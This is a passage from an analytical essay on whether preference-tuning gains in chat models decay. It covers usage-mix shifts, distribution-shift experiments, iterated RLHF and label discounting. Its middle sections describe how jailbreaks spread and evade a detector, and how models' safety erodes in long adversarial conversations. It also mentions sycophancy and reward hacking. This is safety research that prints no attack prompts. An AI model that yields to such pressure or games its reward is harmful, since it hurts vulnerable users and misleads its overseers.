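A change in the mix of requests also does limited damage. It can't push the overall win rate below 52%, the model's win rate on its weakest kind of request. The loss also can't exceed the share of traffic that moved times the largest difference in win rate between kinds of request. Preference drift has no such limit, because users can come to prefer the untuned answers.

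### What people ask ChatGPT for

OpenAI uses a language model to sort a million consumer ChatGPT requests a month by topic, and publishes the results in a dataset called Signals. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reported the figures from the October 2026 release. The last row of the table is the remainder, which covers requests for information, personal conversation and anything the classifier couldn't place.

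| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Everything else | 24.3% | 37.1% |

The combined share of requests for writing and technical help fell 21.6 points in 26 months, or about 0.8 points a month. At that pace, the 30-point change in the invented example would take three years. If win rates differed by at most 18 points between these topics, as in the example, the change since July 2024 would lower a frozen model's win rate by at most 3.9 points.

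That estimate could be too low, because the topics are broad. Writing a short thank-you note and reworking a long contract both count as writing, but tuning may have helped a model much more with one than with the other. If people moved from easy writing tasks to hard ones, the table wouldn't show it.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also covers only accounts that individuals generally manage. It excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) suggest that technical help declined because programmers moved to coding agents and to the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. If the same model serves those products, it may still be getting coding requests that the Signals data doesn't count.

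Chatterji and colleagues applied the same classification instructions to an earlier period. They found that writing fell from 36% to 24% of requests between July 2024 and July 2025, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Most of the move away from writing therefore seems to have happened in that year, and it has slowed since.

The two datasets don't match exactly, though. Chatterji and colleagues put the share of requests unrelated to work at 53% in June 2024 and 73% a year later. OpenAI has since revised its figures for earlier months. The revised series, which Rijo (2026) describes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, starts at 48.4% in July 2024 and reaches only 67.8% in September 2026. Combining the old and new figures would wrongly suggest that people had gone back to using ChatGPT for work. The starting values differ by almost five percentage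 points, or about six months of growth in the revised series.

### New users or new habits?

The mix of ChatGPT requests changed mainly because existing users changed their habits, rather than because new users wanted different things. Chatterji and colleagues found that later sign-ups had a higher share of non-work requests, but that the share also rose among people who had joined earlier. The earliest group they tracked followed the overall trend closely. The mix is therefore likely to change even for a developer whose customers stay the same.

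People can make more requests of one type even as its share of the total falls. Work-related messages on ChatGPT grew from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a day in June 2025, while their share fell from 47% to 27%. If tuning helped most with work, the average gain would have fallen, even though more than three times as many requests a day got the larger benefit.

Newcomers seem to matter more for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic (2026) found that in February 2026, personal use made up 44% of conversations for the newest users of its consumer app and 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Overall, personal use had risen from 35% to 42% since November, and coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%.

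A shift of seven points in three months is almost three times the pace of the topic changes on ChatGPT, but it is a poor basis for extrapolation. The February sample covered a single week, when students in some countries were on winter break, and the rise in personal use coincided with a wave of new sign-ups.

The ten most common work tasks on Claude's consumer app fell from 24% of conversations to 19%. But almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier sample. The change was mostly in how often users requested each task, so a model tuned on a broad set of earlier requests would have been trained on most of these kinds of task.

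### Weekly swings and product launches

Requests also change in cycles, and some of these swings are about as large as the changes over two years. In a June report based on continuous sampling, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by US volunteers, found that schoolwork questions fell by half over winter break.

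These cycles can look like decay. If a model's win rate were 18 points lower on personal requests than on others, its overall win rate would drop by about 2.7 points every weekend and recover on Monday. A team that tested its model on a Wednesday at launch and on a Sunday six months later could mistake this drop for a lasting loss. Comparing results from the same day of the week and the same part of the school year would remove most of the problem.

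Developers cause some of the change in users' requests by improving their products. Image and other media requests to ChatGPT jumped in April 2025, when OpenAI released new image-generation features, then fell back but stayed above their earlier level. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), their share rose again, to 7.8%, after the company launched another image model in April 2026. A product that didn't change would probably see less change in its requests than ChatGPT has.

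### A test on a year of real prompts

Usage data shows how far requests have moved but not how much worse a model does on the new ones. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested the effect on performance using WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with various OpenAI models, contributed by members of the public in return for free access. The conversations run from April 2023 to May 2024, and the researchers kept 479,000 opening prompts in English, each with the model's reply.

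They divided this data in three ways:

- by time, into 12 equal-sized periods that they call months
- by user, into eight groups based on when people first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day
- by location, into nine regions, including California, Moscow and Tokyo

Each test compared two models built from the same base model. One was trained on prompts from, say, Tokyo, and the other, which Seegmiller and Preum call the oracle, was trained on prompts from California. Both then answered 100 other prompts from California, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers ran 192 such tests on each of three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In all, they trained 81 models and made 57,600 comparisons.

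Every model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the OpenAI replies. None went through RLHF, so the results are only indirect evidence about gains from preference tuning.

The researchers mainly used a score called MAUVE to measure how different two sets of prompts were. It groups prompts that a language model represents similarly and compares how common each group is in the two sets. A score near 1 means the sets are very similar, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

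| What differed between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average of the three rates at which the mismatched model lost comparisons, not a 73% fall in the quality of its answers. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42% of their comparisons, so a loss rate of 44% is close to even.

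Excluding ties, the model trained on older data won about 46% of its comparisons across time. That is a fairly small penalty for being up to a year out of date, though it tended to grow with the delay. In one of the worse cases, a model trained on data from months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from month 7 and tied 15%.

The harm from old data could be larger than this, because the oracle's training data wasn't very fresh either. For month 7, the oracle trained on a random sample from months 0 to 7. About half of that sample came from the months used to train the model it was compared with, and only an eighth came from month 7 itself.

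But the harm from changing requests could also be smaller. WildChat's replies came from several OpenAI models. If newer, better models wrote more of the later replies, the oracle would have had better answers to imitate and could have performed better even if users' requests hadn't changed.

The experiment also doesn't measure whether the gain from tuning has decayed, because it compared the older model with a fresher one instead of the untuned reference model. The older model could lose to a fresher model and still keep its whole lead over the reference model. The comparison with a fresher model would still help a team decide whether to retrain.

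### Why did user groups look so much worse than time?

Measured by MAUVE, user groups differed less from one another than time periods did, but training on the wrong group hurt performance far more than training on the wrong period. The 87% loss rate is close to that of the original GPT-3 against InstructGPT (85%), though the comparison is rough because the judges and prompts were different. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, while the losing models here had trained on thousands of real prompts from the same chatbot service. It is hard to believe that the difference between, say, early and late adopters matters as much as instruction tuning.

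The choice of oracle partly explains this. In the time tests, much of the oracle's data came from the same months as its opponent's. In the user and region tests, the oracle trained only on the target group, and its opponent had no data from that group. We should therefore expect the gap to be wider there, though not necessarily this much wider.

Repeated prompts could also inflate the losses. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that people who sent many prompts often reused a template. One template was an instruction to write a very short reply to a pasted message and nothing else. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but this would not remove copies of a template with different messages pasted in. One copy could then land in the oracle's training data and another in the test. The oracle would have learned what kind of reply the template called for, while its opponent might never have trained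 on that template.

Templates probably can't explain most of the gap. Suppose the oracle won every comparison on a templated prompt and 44% of the rest, as in the time tests. To reach 87% overall, templates would have to make up 77% of the test prompts. That might be possible for heavy users, but Seegmiller and Preum describe light users' prompts as varied and less patterned.

If templates were the main cause, the losses should also be much larger for heavy users than for light ones, but they hardly varied between pairs of groups. For each base model, the loss rates had a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points, close to the 3 or so that chance alone would produce with only 100 prompts per comparison. Such uniform losses suggest a cause that all the user-group tests shared, perhaps something in the training or judging.

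One of the region tests supports the same conclusion. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time periods. But the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts, compared with an average of 44% in the time tests, so the measured difference between prompts can't explain the higher loss rate.

A few individuals may also account for some of the regional differences. Two of the Pennsylvania examples are requests for scripts about college sports, and one from Massachusetts is a request for a story about a character in the TV series *Z Nation*. These look more like individual hobbies than regional habits. One of the Paris examples is in French, so the English filter missed at least one prompt.

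To help settle this, the researchers could train a second model on a different random sample from the target group and compare it with the oracle as a control. The two should win equally often. If the oracle still won most comparisons, something other than the difference between groups would be responsible. Seegmiller and Preum include such a random baseline for their similarity scores but not for their loss rates. Without one, the 87% and 88% are hard to interpret, and the time result is the more useful guide to decay.

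### Does preference tuning carry over to new requests?

There is reason to expect RLHF to hold up better than imitation when users' requests change. Imitation teaches a model what a good answer looks like for the kinds of prompt in its training data, while preference tuning can teach broader habits, such as following instructions and leaving out padding, that help with almost any request.

InstructGPT gives this some support, since its 73% win rate over the supervised model was measured on prompts from customers outside the training data. That makes losses of 87% between user groups look even more surprising. But the test customers were using the same product as the training customers at around the same time, so the test can't show how the gain would have held up on requests a year or two later.

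Preference tuning could also generalize poorly to new types of prompts. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, argue that DPO can overfit the preferences in its training data. If the reward implied by the policy is wrong for a new type of prompt, the policy may favor the wrong answers. The same could happen if the policy has learned the mistakes of a separate reward model.

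Once the policy is frozen, the reward model's accuracy on new prompts matters only if the developer uses the reward model to retrain the policy or to choose between answers in production, as in best-of-n sampling.

Unfamiliar prompts can directly reduce the gain from best-of-n sampling. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 answers, the reward model's errors varied as much as the answers' quality did. The table adds a case in which the errors are twice as large.

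| Type of prompt | Standard deviation of the errors | Pairs ranked correctly | Quality gain from best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 75% | 1.8 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 65% | 1.1 |

A 10-point drop in accuracy would therefore remove more than a third of the gain from selection. Both accuracies are within the range Gao and colleagues list for trained reward models. If unfamiliar prompts grew from 10% to 40% of traffic and the weights stayed the same, the average gain from selection would fall by about 12%, from 1.7 to 1.5.

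### Have users' own standards changed?

The usage studies classify what people ask for but don't record which of two answers people would prefer, so they can't measure preference drift. Some indirect evidence of drift exists, but most of it has other explanations.

Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts from WildChat and found that the later ones tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format. A typical early prompt asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", while a later one set out detailed rules for writing prompts for an image generator. They suggest that users' expectations may have changed as well as their topics.

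That is plausible, but their sampling exaggerates the contrast. They drew the early prompts from the 10% most typical of the early period and the later prompts from the 10% least like the earlier data. Also, users who spell out the format they want may have wanted it all along and only later learned to say so. A model that follows instructions well could then please them more than before, with no change in its weights.

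Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, which fits this kind of learning. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 after also adjusting for factors such as country and choice of model. Claude itself rated whether the conversations succeeded. The comparison also leaves out people who tried Claude, didn't like it and left, so experience may not be the cause.

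If people get better at prompting, they may become happier with a frozen model even as the gain from tuning shrinks, because careful prompting may help the reference model more than the tuned one. Similarly, worked examples in the prompt narrowed InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3.

Average preferences can also change because the mix of users changes. According to Rijo, among users whose first names could be classified, those with typically feminine names sent 42.2% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, and the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

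The effect on average preferences is probably small for most prompts. If two groups differ by 20 points in how often they prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, a 9.6-point change in their shares of traffic would move the overall preference by only 1.9 points. That could turn a 51% majority into a minority, but tuning gains little from such narrow majorities, so little would be lost. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 51% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.04, and even a policy tuned with a weak penalty (β = 0.2) would give the more popular answer only 55% of the time.

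The differences can be larger when a product moves into a new country or profession. Sahu and Wells treat this as a mismatch between the people who supplied the training preferences and the people who use the model. Their method tries to prepare for the mismatch during training by looking for the policy that does best under the least favorable preferences within a chosen distance of the collected ones.

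Such protection reduces the gain from tuning when preferences don't change, as the example of the panicking speaker shows. Suppose 69% of annotators prefer the warm answer, and the developer wants to be ready for a true share anywhere between 60% and 78%. Training for the worst case means fitting the policy to 60%. With β = 0.2, the policy then gives the warm answer 88% of the time instead of 98%. This lowers the gain from 0.39 to 0.31 if preferences stay as they were, and lowers the loss by the same amount if they reverse. Protecting against a share as low as 50% would leave the policy with no learned preference between the two answers, and therefore no gain.

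Sahu and Wells report that their method beat earlier robust and ordinary methods on mixtures of preferences it hadn't seen in training. But they tested it on benchmarks, not on real users' preferences over time. A developer would still have to guess how far those preferences might shift before choosing how much of the gain to give up.

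## Do safety gains weaken as attacks change and conversations lengthen?

A fixed model's refusals probably become less effective as people find and share ways around them. However, the best measurement comes from a separate attack detector, whose miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Within a single conversation, several models become much less safe when a user keeps pushing, though some newer models remain safer. The conversation's length alone doesn't seem to be the main reason.

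### Why hostile users are different

Ordinary users change what they ask for without considering what the model was trained on. Hostile users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. When one user finds a wording that works, others copy it.

Suppose a tuned model refuses a harmful request in 99.9% of possible wordings (the numbers are invented). Someone who tries ten wordings has about a 1% chance of getting through. If 1,000 people each try ten different wordings, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed. Once half of all hostile users copy the wording that worked, the model refuses only about half of hostile requests, even though its weights haven't changed.

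The limit on losses from a changing mix of requests offers little protection here, because hostile users seek out the inputs on which the model does worst.

Jailbreaks that work on a frozen model keep working, so unless the operator adds some other defense, the number of known jailbreaks for that model can only grow.

### Ten months of attacks on a detector

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how changing attacks affect a detector, a separate model that labels each prompt as an attack or harmless before the chat model answers. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the detector on the first month's prompts. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later.

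These miss rates apply when the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts. The false alarm rate has to be very low because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, even a 0.1% rate produces about as many false alarms as there are attacks.

Over the whole period, the fixed detector missed about 4% of attacks. A steady rise from 0.2% to 5.5% would have averaged about 3%, so much of the increase may have come in the early months. However, the 4% figure has a margin of error of two points, which is too wide to confirm this.

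Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the misses to 0.3%, as good as retraining on correct human labels. This worked because the popular attacks changed gradually, so each week's detector could still recognize nearly all of the following week's attacks. The retrained detector did poorly when attacks changed suddenly. When Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of machine-generated attack that weren't in the data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

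The dates in this dataset are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks come from just 76 jailbreaks on a website where people voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten of these jailbreaks a day, favoring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals. Votes are a reasonable guide to popularity, but they don't measure how often people used each jailbreak. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Attackers trying to evade it might have made it fail sooner.

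### What does this imply for the model's own refusals?

A detector's miss rate doesn't measure how often a chat model complies, because the two are trained differently and one can fail on an attack that the other resists. Of the attacks that the detector retrained weekly missed, 43% failed to get a harmful answer from the chat model, in some cases because the request wasn't very harmful. A detector can also recognize an old jailbreak that still works on the chat model.

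Developers were also updating their chatbots throughout 2023. Piet and colleagues think attacks changed partly because of these updates, since people needed a new jailbreak once a model resisted the old one. Attackers would have less reason to change their methods against a model that wasn't updated, but their old methods would keep working.

A direct test would try each month's new attacks on the same chat model, but none of the studies described here did this. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) instead kept the prompts the same, giving 726 hostile prompts to four models and later to their successors. Human raters found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had, while the newer models from Mistral and Alibaba gave them somewhat less often than their predecessors. The paper's figures for the size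 of these changes conflict, so only the direction is usable.

The prompts stayed the same while the models changed, so new attacks can't explain these results. One visible difference is that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often. That may have made them more useful on harmless requests, but it also gave them more chances to write something harmful.

Evidence from real conversations is more encouraging. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined dated conversations from WildChat, the public collection Seegmiller and Preum also used. Users' messages did not become more toxic or more complex over time, and the chatbots' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers attribute this drop in toxicity to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

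This is compatible with the detector study. Creo and colleagues measured complexity by properties such as length, variety of vocabulary and readability, and a new jailbreak can be no more complex than an old one and still be unfamiliar to a detector. They also counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt only if a classifier rated the user's words as toxic, which would miss a polite request for dangerous help. And because OpenAI kept updating the models, the fall in toxic answers can't show what would have happened without the updates.

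### What happens within one conversation

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages.

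Each time the model answers, it receives the conversation so far as its input, so the prompt x in the gain formula grows with every message. By the fiftieth exchange, the model is answering a very different prompt from the one it started with, even though its weights haven't changed. A new chat that carries nothing over starts from the original behavior.

Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured the decline in three open-weight models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, either for specialized medical advice or about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 judged every answer. The table shows the share of answers it rated safe.

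| Model and request | First answer | Sixth answer | 51st answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 points between its first and sixth answers, but only 18 more over the next 45 answers.

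More attempts alone can't explain this. If a model had a fixed 90% chance of answering safely each time, 47% of six-answer conversations would contain at least one unsafe answer, but the sixth answer would still be safe 90% of the time. Here the sixth answer was much less safe, so something in the conversation was affecting the model.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause because, as Salmani and Lewis note, the length of the conversation, the user's repeated requests and the model's own earlier concessions all increased together. They used only two requests and one automated judge, so we can't tell from their results how common the problem is. They also didn't run untuned models through the same conversations, so we can't work out how much of the gain from tuning was lost.

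### Are short training examples to blame?

Salmani and Lewis suggest that long conversations cause problems because most safety training uses short, single-prompt examples. If annotators mostly compare answers to a single message, the reward model gets little training data on what makes a good fiftieth answer, and tuning rarely corrects the policy's behavior that late in a conversation.

Length alone does not weaken refusals in every model. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents by padding harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. GPT-5 refused most of the tasks regardless of padding. As the padding grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to somewhere between 10% and 40% (the paper's abstract and results section disagree).

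Even the changes in refusal may have little to do with safety training. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell by half, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, so both models may simply have been failing to follow the task.

More refusal isn't always safer. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) describes a model that tended to withdraw from at-risk users as the conversation went on, which a test for harmful advice alone would miss.

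A conversation's topic seems to matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant character from other roles it can play. In its simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three open-weight models stayed close to the assistant end of this direction during coding and writing help. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody was trying to jailbreak them.

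The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. So a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, and it doesn't seem to drift steadily away from the assistant end as messages accumulate. Drift matters because models far from that end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn.

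Salmani and Lewis found signs that the conversation's history matters too. In the long conversations they studied, the simulated user's messages tended to become safer, according to the classifier, while the assistant's answers became less safe. Both results can be right because a harmless-looking message can refer back to a harmful request.

Safety can fall even in a short conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports 4,000 conversations, each with three messages from a user who intended to treat themselves without a doctor. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of their first answers, 63.0% of their second and 53.1% of their third. Among conversations that began safely, the share that became unsafe at the second answer ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the type of follow-up, so the content of a message mattered even when the number of messages was the same.

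Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second answer, 495 had a safe third answer, though by then the user had already received the unsafe guidance.

Gaps in the training data could still explain these results, but the problem is probably not just a shortage of long conversations. A model may have been trained many times to refuse a blunt request, but rarely to refuse the same request after a sympathetic explanation or after it has already partly complied. These situations become more likely as a conversation continues. A learned habit of agreeing with users could also weaken refusals in longer conversations.

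### Newer models do better in long conversations

If gaps in training are part of the cause, training on the missing situations should help, and it seems to. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations selected because models were likely to fail on them.

The problem remained despite that figure. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. On difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. If the 50% means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate was at most 67%. If it means 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%.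 Either way, that is well below 95%, so the October and May tests evidently differed in difficulty, and the 95% is weak evidence about long conversations in general.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar problem in a model that works on its own for long periods. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training one to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that forgetting is part of the problem for agents. In a chat, where the user often pushes against the model's original instructions, forgetting may matter less than giving in to the user.

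The table shows results Anthropic published in December 2025 on how often each model responded appropriately in three tests about suicide and self-harm. For the last test, Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models, some of which had responded badly, and had the newer model continue them as if it had written the earlier answers itself.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn conversations | Continuing an older model's conversation |
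|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The lower scores for multi-turn conversations don't prove that the models became less safe with each message, because that test also measured whether they asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing. Doing this is harder than responding well to one obviously risky message.

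Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.1 by 1.4 points on single messages and by 30 points in multi-turn conversations. A team that tested only single messages would have missed nearly all of this improvement, or a decline of the same size. Opus 4.5's 91% on the last test shows that a model can often recover even when its earlier answers were poor. It did much worse on a similar test of sycophancy, changing course in only 10% of older conversations, though Anthropic hadn't selected those for bad answers.

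Later updates changed safety in long conversations less. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 roughly matched its predecessor in multi-turn tests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often. An update can therefore affect safety differently in short and long conversations, so each needs its own test.

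If a model isn't updated but becomes less safe as a conversation goes on, its average safety gain shrinks over time only if people's conversations change. Suppose it answers safely 98% of the time early in a conversation and 60% of the time late in a difficult one. If those late exchanges grow from 2% to 10% of traffic, unsafe answers rise from 2.8% to 5.8% of the total. Rerunning the single-message tests from launch would show no change.

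## Does retraining on fresh feedback restore the gains?

In simulations, collecting new preferences and retraining produces a clearly better model than one round of RLHF, but most of the improvement comes within three rounds and some overoptimization remains. Retraining changes only the policy πₜ in the gain formula, so it can restore a gain lost to new requests or tastes only if the new labels reflect them.

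### What a second round changes

In each round of iterated RLHF, annotators label answers from the latest policy, so the new labels can cover the kinds of answer that the previous reward model scored incorrectly.

The earlier example of answer length shows why this helps. A reward model trained only on short answers could push the policy to write 700-word answers. In a second round, annotators might compare answers of 600 and 700 words. The shorter one is worth 0.63 more, so they prefer it about 65% of the time. A reward model trained on both batches can learn that quality rises with length and then falls. One trained only on the second batch might learn that shorter is better, and the next policy could write answers of under 100 words.

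Developers who retrain on fresh feedback have to choose which preference data to keep. They can pool all the labels, keep only the latest batch, or draw a fixed-size sample from every batch. They also have to choose whether to use the newest reward model or some combination of all of them, and whether to start the policy each round from the original supervised model, the last tuned policy, or a blend of the two.

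Developers have retrained models in rounds since the early days of RLHF. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic did so in 2022 because its reward models were unreliable on high-scoring answers, which it attributed to a lack of training data for such answers. It started each round from the supervised model. Meta later put Llama 3 through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

### Four simulated rounds

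Wolf and colleagues compared these choices using a 410-million-parameter policy, which is tiny by current standards. In each of four rounds, the 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled answers to 1,000 prompts, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

Pooling all the labels worked best and was already ahead in the second round. The gold score of the first-round model fell below zero when the policy moved beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model had positive gold scores at that distance, whichever labels the researchers kept.

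Pooling labels across rounds helps partly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 labels, while the models it was compared with had 1,000. A reward model trained on 1,000 labels sampled from all four rounds did only slightly better than one trained on the latest 1,000, so the number of labels seems to have mattered more than mixing old and new ones.

Fresh labels also helped without increasing the amount of training data. In one setup, the fourth-round reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 labels, no more than the first-round model had, and the policy started from the same point in both rounds. The fourth-round model still held up much better under heavy tuning. The main difference was that its labels compared answers from an already tuned policy. This setup had only four seeds, but it is the cleanest evidence in the study that fresh feedback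 repairs a reward model.

Combining reward models was less useful than pooling the labels. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the newest one. By the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score from 160-million-parameter models did nearly as well as pooling the labels.

Gains shrank after the third round for most methods. By then the average proxy and gold scores had moved closer together, but averages can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, which influence tuning the most. A comparison of the full score distributions showed that the mismatch between proxy and gold scores grew again at high KL in every round.

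More rounds of retraining may not remove the mismatch between the reward model and the policy's current answers. The process would settle if retraining the reward model on the latest policy's answers produced the same reward model. The known proof that repeated retraining reaches such a point assumes that a small change in the reward model has only a limited effect on the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

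The same gold model supplied the labels in every round, and all the prompts came from one dataset. The experiment therefore tests whether fresh labels reduce reward hacking, but not whether they make up for changes in users' requests or tastes.

### Restart or continue?

Restarting from the supervised model was the safest choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Blending the old and new weights steadily improved policies on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

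The formula for the best policy helps to explain this. After one round, the best policy is proportional to π₀ · e^(r₁/β), where r₁ is the first reward model's score. If the next round starts from that policy and measures the KL penalty from it, the rewards add up. After k rounds the best policy is proportional to

π₀ · e^((r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)/β)

An error in r₁ therefore stays in the policy even after the developer replaces the first reward model. If the developer restarts, only rₖ remains in the exponent.

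In an invented example, the reference model flatters half the time and β is 0.2. The first reward model wrongly scores flattery 0.5 above a frank answer, and every later one correctly scores it 0.3 below.

| Round | Flattery after restarting each time | Flattery after continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 18% | 73% |
| 3 | 18% | 38% |
| 4 | 18% | 12% |

Restarting each round from the same model removes the earlier mistake at once, but progress then stops because every round repeats the same tuning. Continuing from the latest model removes the mistake more slowly but eventually gives better results. A developer who restarts could get the same results by weakening the KL penalty, but the model would then depend more heavily on the newest reward model.

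In practice, continued training can fail where the formula predicts recovery. A policy that almost always flatters will rarely produce a frank answer during training, so the new reward model has few chances to reward one. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the failed runs to the policy's answers becoming less varied after long tuning. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o avoided this problem by restoring the old weights instead of trying to train the sycophancy away.

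### When do old labels go out of date?

Pooling old and new labels assumes that the old ones are still correct. If users' tastes change, the old labels still favor the old taste, and they may far outnumber the new ones.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes non-stationary DPO, which handles changing preferences by giving older ones less weight. A simple version of the idea multiplies each preference pair's loss by γ^a, where a is the pair's age in rounds and γ is between 0 and 1.

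Suppose the panicking speaker example now has eight equal batches of labels. The warm answer gets 69% of the labels in each of the first six batches, but only 31% in the last two, after tastes reverse. Pooled equally, the labels still favor the warm answer by 60% to 40%, and a policy tuned with β = 0.2 would give that answer 87% of the time. With γ = 0.5, the labels favor the blunt answer by the same margin, and the policy would give the warm answer only 13% of the time.

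Discounting wastes data if tastes haven't changed. The information in weighted labels depends on (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each batch's weight. With γ = 0.5, the eight batches carry about as much information as three equally weighted ones, so random errors in the measured preferences grow by about 64%.

This explains why some researchers recommend keeping every label while others discount old ones. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, keeping old labels helps because they are still correct, even though they cover answers the policy no longer writes. Discounting old labels helps when people would now choose differently between the same two answers.

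The two kinds of aging can also happen together. For example, users might tire of a sympathetic tone but still want correct arithmetic. Discounting all labels by date would correct the tone but throw away useful evidence about arithmetic. A developer could instead discount only the old labels for the kinds of prompt on which preferences have changed, if there are enough new labels to identify those prompts.

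Discounting old preferences also works poorly if the policy continues from the last round, because the old reward models still count in full in the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ, even if the new one gives those preferences little weight. Preference drift is therefore another reason to restart.

### Reweighting labels instead of buying new ones

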